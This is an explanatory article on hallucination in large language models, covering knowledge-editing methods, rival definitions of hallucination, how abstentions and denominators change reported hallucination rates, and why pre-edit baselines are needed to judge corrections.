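# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, datasets, and showing the error before measuring the fix

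## How a language model answers a factual question, and how an answer is corrected

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way, and some of their answers are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning non-factual content presented as fact, though some use the word instead for output that departs from a given source text. Retraining a model from scratch to remove one false answer would be very expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of a single training run of LLaMA, an early model from Meta, at over $2.4 million. Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to correct one answer at a time. Judging whether such a correction worked requires some understanding of how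 the model produced the original answer.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which OpenAI's GPT models reliably predict "Seattle". For a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches a stopping point.

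The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments in which people did worse at this task than relatively small models. The task does not reward truth as such, and a falsehood that many web pages repeat is a good prediction of what the next web page will contain. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model, among other things, to be a helpful and honest assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

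The word "Seattle" is not in the prompt about the Space Needle, so the information must come from the model's weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt. It is not stored as a readable list of facts, so an outside observer can see only which answers the model makes probable for which questions.

### Why one model gives two answers

A model's answer depends both on the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens and on the rule for choosing a token from them (the decoding rule). For example, suppose a model is asked "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" and assigns these invented probabilities to the first token of its answer: 0.6 for "Ilya", 0.3 for "Jakub" and 0.1 for "I", which would begin a reply such as "I do not know".

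Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it yields "Ilya" every time, so the reader never sees that "Jakub" had a 30% probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Jakub" comes up in about three runs out of ten. If the same model answers the same question in two independent runs, the chance that the answers begin with different tokens is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 54%.

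A setting called temperature gives a range of options between these rules. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Researchers who want reproducible results usually set the temperature to zero, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* Even then, tiny rounding differences between computers can change the choice when the top probabilities are nearly equal.

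The wording of the question also affects the answer, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt. Huang and colleagues collected questions that three models had answered wrongly, then asked for the same facts in other forms, such as a paraphrase or a multiple-choice question. The models got some of these right before anyone had corrected them. Chance may explain part of this, since a yes-or-no question is easy to guess, but a model that answers one wording wrongly may still answer another correctly.

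### A fact as a triple, a correction as an edit

To work on thousands of facts at once, researchers need a uniform way of writing them down. They use the knowledge triple (s, r, o), made up of a subject, a relation and an object. (Space Needle, city, Seattle) is one. An edit adds a second object:

e = (s, r, o, o*)

Here o is the old object and o* is the new one that the model should give instead. The standing example in Huang and colleagues is

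e = (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki).

The example dates from 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would take over as chief scientist. A model whose training text ended before that day would probably predict "Ilya Sutskever", which was correct when people wrote the text. A triple carries no date, so o* needs to be rechecked each time. In this case it is still correct. Pachocki (2026) signed *Perplexity and Intelligence* as OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan gave him the same title on 4 December.

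The notation doesn't specify whether o* is true or what makes o the "old" object, and both matter later. In CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test their editing method, the new object is always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out. This suits a test of whether a method can write an arbitrary fact into a model, which is different from repairing a mistake. The old object might be the answer this particular model gives today, or merely an answer that used to be correct.

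### Ways to change the answer

The simplest way to correct an answer is to put the new fact before the question, as in "The chief scientist of OpenAI is Jakub Pachocki. Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" This method is called in-context editing (ICE), and it changes none of the model's weights. The correction lasts only as long as the fact stays in the prompt, and someone has to know which fact to put there.

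In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program takes the user's question, looks for relevant passages in a collection of documents or on the web, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right passage, or if the model relies on its parametric knowledge when the passage contradicts it.

**Fine-tuning.** Developers can also continue training on a small set of examples, here the new fact. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) treats fine-tuning and knowledge editing as separate ways of updating a model. Huang and colleagues count fine-tuning on single facts as one kind of knowledge editing, which they take to cover any change to a model's answer about a particular fact that avoids retraining from scratch. They test three versions:

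- FT-L trains one layer of the model (a model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below) and caps how far any weight may move, in order to protect other facts. It tries to make all the tokens of the new answer probable from the last position of the prompt alone.
- FT-M trains the same layer with a more ordinary objective, in which each token of the answer follows the tokens before it and only the answer counts towards the training error. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits the idea to Damien de Mijolla.
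- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them, whose product adds a correction to a large weight matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 8 has 65,536 between them.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for correcting a fact by rewriting a model's weights, came out of an attempt to find where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues ran a GPT-2 model on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which made its predictions worse. They then restored internal states from the first run one at a time to see which brought the right answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

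ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a module as a lookup table. The input is a vector k* that represents the subject, and the output is a vector that encodes what the model associates with that subject. The method first searches for an output vector v* that makes the model produce the new object. It then replaces W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk* = v*, chosen to change the other entries in the table as little as possible. The difference between the two matrices is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank one" means. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the tracing results give no insight into which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in that layer.

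MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. It writes each fact in one direction only. For example, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) says that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, which would be surprising if an edit changed what the model believes.

GRACE corrects a model's answers with an external memory. It leaves the weights unchanged and attaches a table of corrections, called the codebook, to one layer. Each entry has a key, which is the internal state that a faulty input produced at that layer, a replacement state that leads to the right answer, and a radius. When a new input produces a state within the radius of a stored key, GRACE swaps in the replacement. Otherwise the original model answers as before, so a rewording of the question whose state falls outside the radius still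 gets the wrong answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE to correct a stream of errors observed in use, so each edit starts from an input the model answered incorrectly.

These methods differ widely in how well they work, and part of the apparent difference comes from the way researchers score them.

### Free generation and teacher forcing

A dataset supplies a gold answer for each question, which is the answer treated as correct. Suppose the gold answer is "Jakub Pachocki" and consists of exactly two tokens, although real models would probably split the surname into more. Suppose also that a weak edit has left the model's earlier probabilities unchanged, at 0.6 for "Ilya" and 0.3 for "Jakub".

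In free generation, the model continues from its own output. Under greedy decoding, it produces "Ilya", which is added to its input, and then produces "Sutskever". Any user would see that this answer is wrong.

Teacher forcing feeds the model the gold answer's earlier tokens in place of its own. Suppose the gold answer is "Jakub Pachocki" and the model's top choice for the first token is "Ilya", which doesn't match. The program then supplies "Jakub". Given that name and a question about OpenAI's chief scientist, the model may well assign "Pachocki" a probability of 0.95, which gives a match on the second token. The edit then scores 50%, even though it has not changed the model's answer. With a gold answer of ten tokens, a model that goes wrong only at the first could score 90%.

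Teacher forcing is normal in training, where the right continuation is available, but in a test it gives the model part of the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared teacher forcing with free generation on Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta, with task instructions in the prompt and everything else unchanged. ROME's score fell from 0.930 under teacher forcing to 0.851 in free generation, and GRACE's fell from 0.412 to 0.036.

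They also found that the usual tests cut the output off at the length of the gold answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The gold answer is "April 1st", so a test that stops there marks the reply as correct.

Free generation without the cut-off fixes the scoring, but no scoring rule can show from the edited model's answer alone whether the edit corrected an error. Suppose the edited model is asked who OpenAI's chief scientist is and answers "Jakub Pachocki". The edit may have replaced a wrong answer. The model may instead have learned of the change from training text written after May 2024, and would have given the same answer without the edit. Or its answer may have varied with the wording of the question or the random draw. ROME takes only the subject, the relation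 and the new object as input, so it runs the same way in all three cases, and the answer afterwards looks the same. Crediting the edit with a correction therefore requires knowing how the model answered before it.

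## What counts as a hallucination: the definitions and what surveys of the research found

Checking how a model answered before a correction requires deciding which answers count as errors, and researchers disagree on this. For example, some call the outdated answer "Ilya Sutskever" a hallucination, and others do not, because it matches the text the model learned from. How an evaluator counts "I don't know" matters just as much, because the same test results can give a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54% for the same model.

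### From bad translations to false answers

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a vivid perception that has no outside stimulus. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's use in AI research back to machine translation, where small changes to a sentence could make a system produce an unrelated translation. Researchers on automatic summarisation then adopted the term. Maynez and colleagues (2020) applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true.

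A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues divides hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination cannot be verified from the source, whether or not it is true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article about a company that missed analysts' expectations. A summary saying that the company exceeded expectations contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary added the company's founding year, which the article does not mention, that would be an extrinsic hallucination.

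Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". People often ask a chatbot a question without providing a source, so many researchers broadened the definition to use established facts about the world instead. "Hallucination" came to mean a fluent statement that is false. Fluency is a large part of the problem because it makes errors harder to spot. Older and simpler language models often wrote obvious nonsense, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out.

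Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that a model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Liu and colleagues think it is too late to replace the term, and they are probably right. The harder problem is that people who accept the word use it for different things.

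### The competing definitions

The simplest definition of hallucination is non-factual content, which Huang and colleagues use in their study of knowledge editing. An evaluator needs only the model's answer and a gold answer to apply it. The cause of the error does not matter, so Huang and colleagues count the Sutskever answer as a hallucination even though they attribute the error to "the outdated information contained in LLMs".

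Several well-known definitions are close to this one but add a word or two. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations first as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true" and later as "plausible but false statements". The first description is narrower if "confidently" is meant as a condition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, combine the two as "confident, plausible falsehoods". They prove their theorems about an abstract set of errors, which avoids having to define what belongs in it.

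A widely cited survey by Lei Huang and colleagues splits hallucination into factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or makes them up. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from the text in the prompt, or from the logic of the model's own answer. A true statement that contradicts a supplied document is therefore a faithfulness hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the split as one between correctness about the world and adherence to context.

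In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to classing factual errors as hallucinations. In their view, factuality depends on whether a statement agrees with an outside authority, and hallucination depends on whether it agrees with what the model had access to. They keep the older terms but redefine one. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the prompt. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt can neither support nor refute.

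Bang and colleagues illustrate this with three questions. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That was false by the end of 2024, after Paris had hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a model produces an extrinsic hallucination by describing the collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. In the third, the prompt contains a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model's answer, "Paris", is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

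Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating. Training data differ between models, so the same false sentence could be a hallucination from one model and not from another. The definition is hard to apply because developers rarely publish their training data in full. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia, and count wrong or unverifiable answers as hallucinations. In practice, this tests factual accuracy on facts the model should have seen. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but matches another page in the training data would count as a hallucination in the test, but not under the definition.

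Other researchers hold the stricter view that an unsupported statement is a hallucination even when it is true. Maynez and colleagues applied this rule to summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, applies it when the model works from a supplied text, and otherwise checks answers against established world knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, more broadly defines hallucinated information as "not fully grounded or verifiable". Requiring support suits a summary of a patient's medical notes, where a doctor needs to know that every line comes from the notes. The requirement is harder to apply to a question answered from parametric knowledge, since the evaluator must decide what would count as support.

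Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They treat a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. So neither "I don't know" nor "I am not sure, but maybe Ilya Sutskever" counts as a hallucination, even though the name in the second is wrong. They make this distinction because a false statement without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. They reject plausibility as the criterion because current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output would meet it.

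Their formal definition leads to some odd results. It labels questions, not single responses, and it depends on re-elicitation, which means asking for the same fact again under other wordings, instructions or decoding settings. A question that the model fails at first but answers correctly under another condition counts as a "semantic illusion", one of their two types of hallucination. The formula makes no exception for a first response of "I don't know", so a model that abstains at first and answers correctly after a rewording has hallucinated, strictly by the definition. Conversely, if a model confidently gives a false name, never gets the name right, and abstains under just one other wording, the question counts as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

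Kim and colleagues call their second type of hallucination "confabulation", meaning that the model answers wrongly under every condition tried and expresses no uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word differently, for arbitrary answers that may contradict each other when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The two uses overlap, since a model may give a different wrong answer each time. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense.

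Liu and colleagues try to fit these definitions into one scheme. They ask an evaluator to specify a reference world (whatever settles what is true), a view (the part of that world available to the model), and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). These determine whether each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the real world.

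The scheme is a useful checklist, but it does not quite cover every earlier definition. Under the strict rule for summaries, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is a hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would by default mark it unknown and not count it. They also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, not cases where training has pushed a model to sound sure when it is not. Their formal test checks only whether claims are false, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

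### Six responses under five definitions

The differences are easiest to see on a single example. Take the question "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?", to which the gold answer is Jakub Pachocki, and consider these responses:

- The model learned of Pachocki's appointment in training and names him.
- The model's training data end before the appointment, and it names Ilya Sutskever.
- The model makes up a name that belongs to nobody at OpenAI.
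- The model has seen nothing about the appointment, picks a name from among OpenAI's researchers, and happens to say "Jakub Pachocki".
- The model says "I don't know".
- The user asks for a summary of a 2023 article that names Sutskever as chief scientist, and the model writes that the chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki.

The table shows which of these count as hallucinations. It assumes that the model expresses no doubt, except where it says "I don't know".

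| Response | Non-factual content | Factuality or faithfulness error | Inconsistent with training data or prompt | Unsupported, even if true | Confidently incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outdated answer | Yes | Yes, factuality | No | Depends on whether old text counts as support | Yes |
| Invented name | Yes | Yes, factuality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky true guess | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
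| "I don't know" | No | No | No | No | No |
| True summary that contradicts its source | No | Yes, faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Depends on the gold answer |

All five definitions agree on how to classify the correct answer, the invented name and "I don't know". They disagree on the other responses, for a different reason in each case.

The definitions disagree about the outdated answer because some compare a statement with the world and others compare it with the model's training data. They disagree about the summary because some compare it with the world and others with the prompt. All five would have counted an invented name in the summary as a hallucination, so the disagreement arises only because the world has changed since 2023. Confident incorrectness doesn't settle whether the summary is a hallucination, because Kim and colleagues test only questions without a source text. An evaluator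 would have to choose whether to take the gold answer from the article or from current facts.

Bang and colleagues' definition does not settle whether a lucky guess is a hallucination, because training data that never mention the appointment are neither consistent nor inconsistent with a guess about it. Their Storyhouse example suggests that an answer is a hallucination if its subject is absent from the data, but the bookstore in the example does not exist, so the model's description could not have been true by luck. Their test on Wikipedia questions counts a right answer as correct even if it was a guess. Nearly every test that compares answers with a gold answer does the same, because a lucky guess can have the same wording as an answer learned from the training data.

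The agreement about "I don't know" is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator can define hallucination to exclude abstentions and still use a scoring program that counts them. Huang and colleagues collected hallucinations by comparing models' responses with gold answers. An abstention doesn't match the gold answer, so this kind of comparison marks it as an error unless a separate step removes it.

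### Which definitions researchers use

Kim and colleagues checked how common each definition is. They sorted the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title that appeared at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025. The largest group, 40%, counts any factual error as a hallucination, however confident the model sounds. Another 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and the remaining 4% as output that contradicts itself.

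The 35% probably overstates support for the definition Kim and colleagues favour, because it includes papers that say only "plausible". In their paper-by-paper classification, only 15 of the 32 papers in the confident or plausible group treat hallucination and uncertainty as distinct, which also suggests that support is lower. Another 7 use signs of uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and 10 treat all wrong outputs alike. Across all 91 papers, 25 make the distinction.

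Some of the sorting is debatable. Kim and colleagues put the knowledge-editing study by Huang and colleagues in the confident group, though it defines hallucination simply as non-factual information. They put *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error, though Bang and colleagues argue against that view in it. None of the four categories fits a definition based on training data. Moving a paper or two changes the percentages by only a point or so, and the field would still have no majority definition after many such changes. Selecting papers by title also leaves out research on the same errors under names like "factuality" or "truthfulness".

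The researchers behind these papers seem to agree with each other more than their papers do. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors before telling them about the proposed definition. Twenty-three (95.8%) said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four (16.7%) said that their own work did so. Respondents could also choose several dimensions as the most important for sorting hallucinations. The most popular, with 19 votes, was whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and misapplies it. Few chose the type of task.

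The survey had only 24 respondents, so each accounts for about four percentage points. If they were a random sample of authors in the field, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 80% to 99% for the first figure and from about 7% to 36% for the second. There is no evidence that the sample was random, since Kim and colleagues give no response rate, and people who care about definitions may be more willing to answer questions about them. The survey also used "uncertainty" to cover both replies such as "I don't know" and statistical methods that estimate how unsure a model is. A researcher could therefore believe that hallucination detection differs from uncertainty estimation without having any view on how to score an abstention. The survey is decent evidence, supported by the audit, that many authors see a gap between what they think is right and what they did, but it cannot show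 how wide that gap is.

### What "I don't know" does to a hallucination rate

On a test with one right answer per question, every response is right, wrong or an abstention. A hallucination rate has the wrong answers on top of the fraction, but evaluators put different things underneath. OpenAI's article on hallucination reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI divides by all questions, but the same results yield these rates:

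| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not answer correctly | 33% | 99% |

All three rates are reasonable measures. The first is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The third is how often the model makes something up, rather than admitting it can't answer, when it fails to produce the right answer.

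The third rate comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its page defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Readers easily mistake this for a share of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that description, the correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The figures make sense under Artificial Analysis's definition, where the model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of the total. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives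 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reports.

This rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the three lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's page in December 2026. The rate can also rise when a model improves. For example, a model that answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on 30 has a rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%. If a search tool lets it correctly answer 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it gives no more false answers than before, but its rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%.

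The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model attempted. On their Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o scored 45%, slightly better than the 48% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama model refused to answer 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. As a share of all questions, the Llama model gave about 8% wrong answers and GPT-4o about 43%. Bang and colleagues avoid misleading readers by reporting the refusal rate and the share of correct answers beside the hallucination rate. GPT-4o's share of correct answers was six times the Llama model's.

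With longer responses, an evaluator must also choose between counting claims and counting whole responses. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows both. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the first measure, at 12.9%, and slightly better on the second, at 20.6%.

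Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy scores lead models to guess because they treat a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50%, and with three points it is 75%. Plain accuracy sets L to zero, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. In the SimpleQA results above, o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24% to 22%, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

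A method can lower the first rate in the table without correcting anything, by making the model abstain more. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method of this kind on four advanced models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Errors fell in all four models, but so did the share of correct answers. That may be better for a user who would prefer no answer to a false one, but it does not correct a wrong answer, as replacing "Ilya Sutskever" with "Jakub Pachocki" would. A study that claims to correct hallucinations therefore needs to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, before and after the change.

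### For and against the non-factual definition

There is a strong practical case for the non-factual definition. An evaluator can apply it to any model by reading the output, without access to the weights or the training data. It also tracks the harm to the user. If someone puts the wrong chief scientist's name in a letter, the letter is wrong even if the name was correct when the model's training data were collected. The definition covers only what a model presents as fact, so it excludes fiction, where people want a model to invent things.

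Bang and colleagues' main objection concerns outdated facts. A model that gives last year's answer has reproduced its training data correctly, unlike one that describes an imaginary bookstore, so a single rate for both hides the difference. They add that the remedies differ. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents invented answers, but a model may be sure of a stale answer, and correcting it requires new information. This is a good objection to using a single rate to diagnose what is wrong with a model, but it has less force in a test of corrections. Replacing stale facts is one of the main uses of knowledge editing, and a definition that excluded the Sutskever answer would exclude the standard example of an error to repair. Researchers can keep the broad definition and record which errors are merely out of date.

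Disputed facts are harder to handle. Reference works credit different people with inventing the radio, for example, so an answer may agree with one and contradict another. *HALoGEN* acknowledges that truth "can be pluralistic" and that sources conflict, so it names a single source of truth for each task. An evaluator who chose a different source could judge the same answers differently. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contain evidence for it. The evaluator then doesn't have to take sides, but plainly false claims that are widely repeated also don't count as hallucinations.

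Liu and colleagues suggest judging answers against a bounded and dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, rather than claiming to measure absolute truth. Huang and colleagues did something similar, drawing their facts from the public database Wikidata on 8 September 2024. They also dropped questions for which Wikidata listed more than one answer, which removes many ambiguous cases, but not those where Wikidata lists a single answer and other sources disagree. Strictly, a "non-factual" answer in their data is one that differs from what Wikidata contained on that day. The difference between this and a false answer is negligible for most questions about who holds a post or where a building stands. It matters more for history, medicine and politics, and it grows as the snapshot ages.

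Whatever the source, the definition applies only to a particular model's output, so a question that many models answer incorrectly is not itself a hallucination.

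## Why the error must be shown before the fix is measured

If researchers edit every fact in a dataset and then count the right answers, the count includes questions the model answered correctly before the edit. A drug trial would have the same problem if some of its patients had never been ill.

Huang and colleagues raised this objection to the datasets that knowledge-editing studies commonly use, and ran a small preliminary study to support it. The objection is correct in principle, but it explains less about their figures than they suggest.

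### Three rates behind one score

Let k be the pre-edit accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly before any edit. Let s be the repair rate, the share of its wrong answers that the edit makes right, and let d be the damage rate, the share of its right answers that the edit makes wrong. Then k(1 − d) of the questions were right and stay right, and (1 − k)s were wrong and become right. The post-edit accuracy P is the sum:

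P = k(1 − d) + (1 − k)s

Most studies report accuracy after editing, P, but readers need the repair rate, s, to know whether editing corrects errors. The same P can go with very different values of s. Suppose two methods both reach 80% accuracy after editing. The first started at 80% and may have done nothing, while the second started at 20% and, if it made no correct answers wrong, repaired three quarters of the errors.

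Solving for the repair rate gives

s = (P − k(1 − d)) / (1 − k)

so a researcher who knows P and k still needs d. It may seem odd that teaching a model the right answer could damage a right answer, but a clumsy edit can garble the output. FT-L, for example, pushes up the probability of every token of the answer at the same position, so the edited model might start a person's name with the surname.

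A high pre-edit accuracy also makes the differences between methods look smaller. When pre-edit accuracy is k = 60%, a method that repairs every error scores only 20 points higher than one that repairs half of them, provided neither makes any correct answers wrong.

### What the scores for Llama2-7B imply

In the preliminary study, Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on three existing datasets, before and after editing the model. The table gives the accuracy they reported and, in brackets, the repair rate the formula implies if the edits did no damage.

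| | WikiData-recent | ZsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.40% | 37.49% | 61.35% |
| FT-L | 56.30% (16.9%) | 53.82% (26.1%) | 66.70% (13.8%) |
| MEMIT | 97.10% (94.5%) | 95.86% (93.4%) | 94.68% (86.2%) |
| ROME | 97.37% (95.0%) | 96.86% (95.0%) | 95.91% (89.4%) |
| FT-M | 100% (100%) | 99.98% (over 99.9%) | 100% (100%) |
| LoRA | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

None of the three datasets was built from Llama2-7B's own mistakes. WikiData-recent consists of triples that people added to Wikidata after July 2022. These are meant to be facts that an older model cannot know, but a fact may have been true long before someone added it. ZsRE contains questions written from templates, such as "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?". WikiBio does contain real hallucinations, but they are GPT-3's, and nobody had checked that Llama2-7B would make the same mistakes. As *A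 Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* describes, GPT-3 wrote 238 biographies, annotators marked the inaccurate sentences, and each edit replaces one of these with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia.

The baseline matters most for FT-L. Its score of 66.70% on WikiBio is only 5.35 points above the unedited model's. If FT-L damaged no right answers, it repaired 13.8% of the wrong ones, far fewer than the two thirds that the score alone might suggest. If it damaged 5% of the right answers, it repaired about 21.8% of the wrong ones. In a set of 10,000 questions, the first case means 535 repairs and no new errors, and the second means about 842 repairs and 307 new errors. FT-L could even have repaired every wrong answer and reached the same score, if it damaged 54% of the right ones. That is very unlikely, but only a question-by-question comparison can rule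 it out.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* had earlier tested four of these methods on the same three datasets, using the chat version of the same model. Its scores are all within 0.6 points of those of Huang and colleagues. Its results table has no row for the unedited model, so readers could not tell that the model had achieved most of FT-L's 66.33% on WikiBio before the edit.

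High scores do limit what the repair and damage rates can be. ROME's 95.91% on WikiBio implies a repair rate of at least 89.4%, and a higher one if the edit also made some correct answers wrong. The damage rate can be at most 6.7%, which would require every wrong answer to have been repaired. With a score of 100%, every question is right after the edit, so every question that was wrong before has been repaired.

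Huang and colleagues argue that high post-edit scores on these datasets "cannot faithfully reflect the true effectiveness in correcting real-world hallucinations". That was a fair complaint while the baseline was unknown, since a model that scored 97% after editing could have scored 97% before it. But their own measurement of the baseline resolves much of this problem. With a baseline of 47%, a post-edit score of 97% is good evidence that the method repaired nearly all the errors, at least as this test defines them.

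FT-M scored 100% on two of these datasets but only about 60% when Huang and colleagues tried it on verified hallucinations of the same model. Questions that the model already answered correctly cannot explain the gap, because removing them would have left FT-M's score at 100%. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues edited only questions that the unedited models had failed. Under the traditional scoring, the methods still averaged 95.6%, the same as on ZsRE, which they had not filtered. The explanation must lie in the facts being edited or in the scoring.

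### What "accuracy" meant in the preliminary study

Huang and colleagues write that they followed the evaluation setting of *A Comprehensive Study*, which ran its experiments in EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit. The formula printed in that study awards a point when the model's answer equals the target, which looks like all-or-nothing scoring. But according to the toolkit's documentation, ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, the program finds the most probable token at each position, compares it with the correct one, and averages the results, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. In March 2025 EasyEdit's developers added a stricter evaluation, based on the work of Yang and colleagues, and described the existing one as "the original token-level teacher-forcing paradigm".

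The preliminary study came out in 2024, so its accuracy figures are very probably shares of tokens, not of questions. The WikiBio baseline also suggests this. Its targets are whole sentences from Wikipedia, and an unedited model is very unlikely to reproduce 61% of them word for word. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that on WikiGen, an older editing dataset, the unedited model's first ten tokens matched the target in less than 1% of cases. Getting 61% of the tokens right is much easier when the program supplies all the earlier ones. For example, after "She studied law at the University", most models will predict "of".

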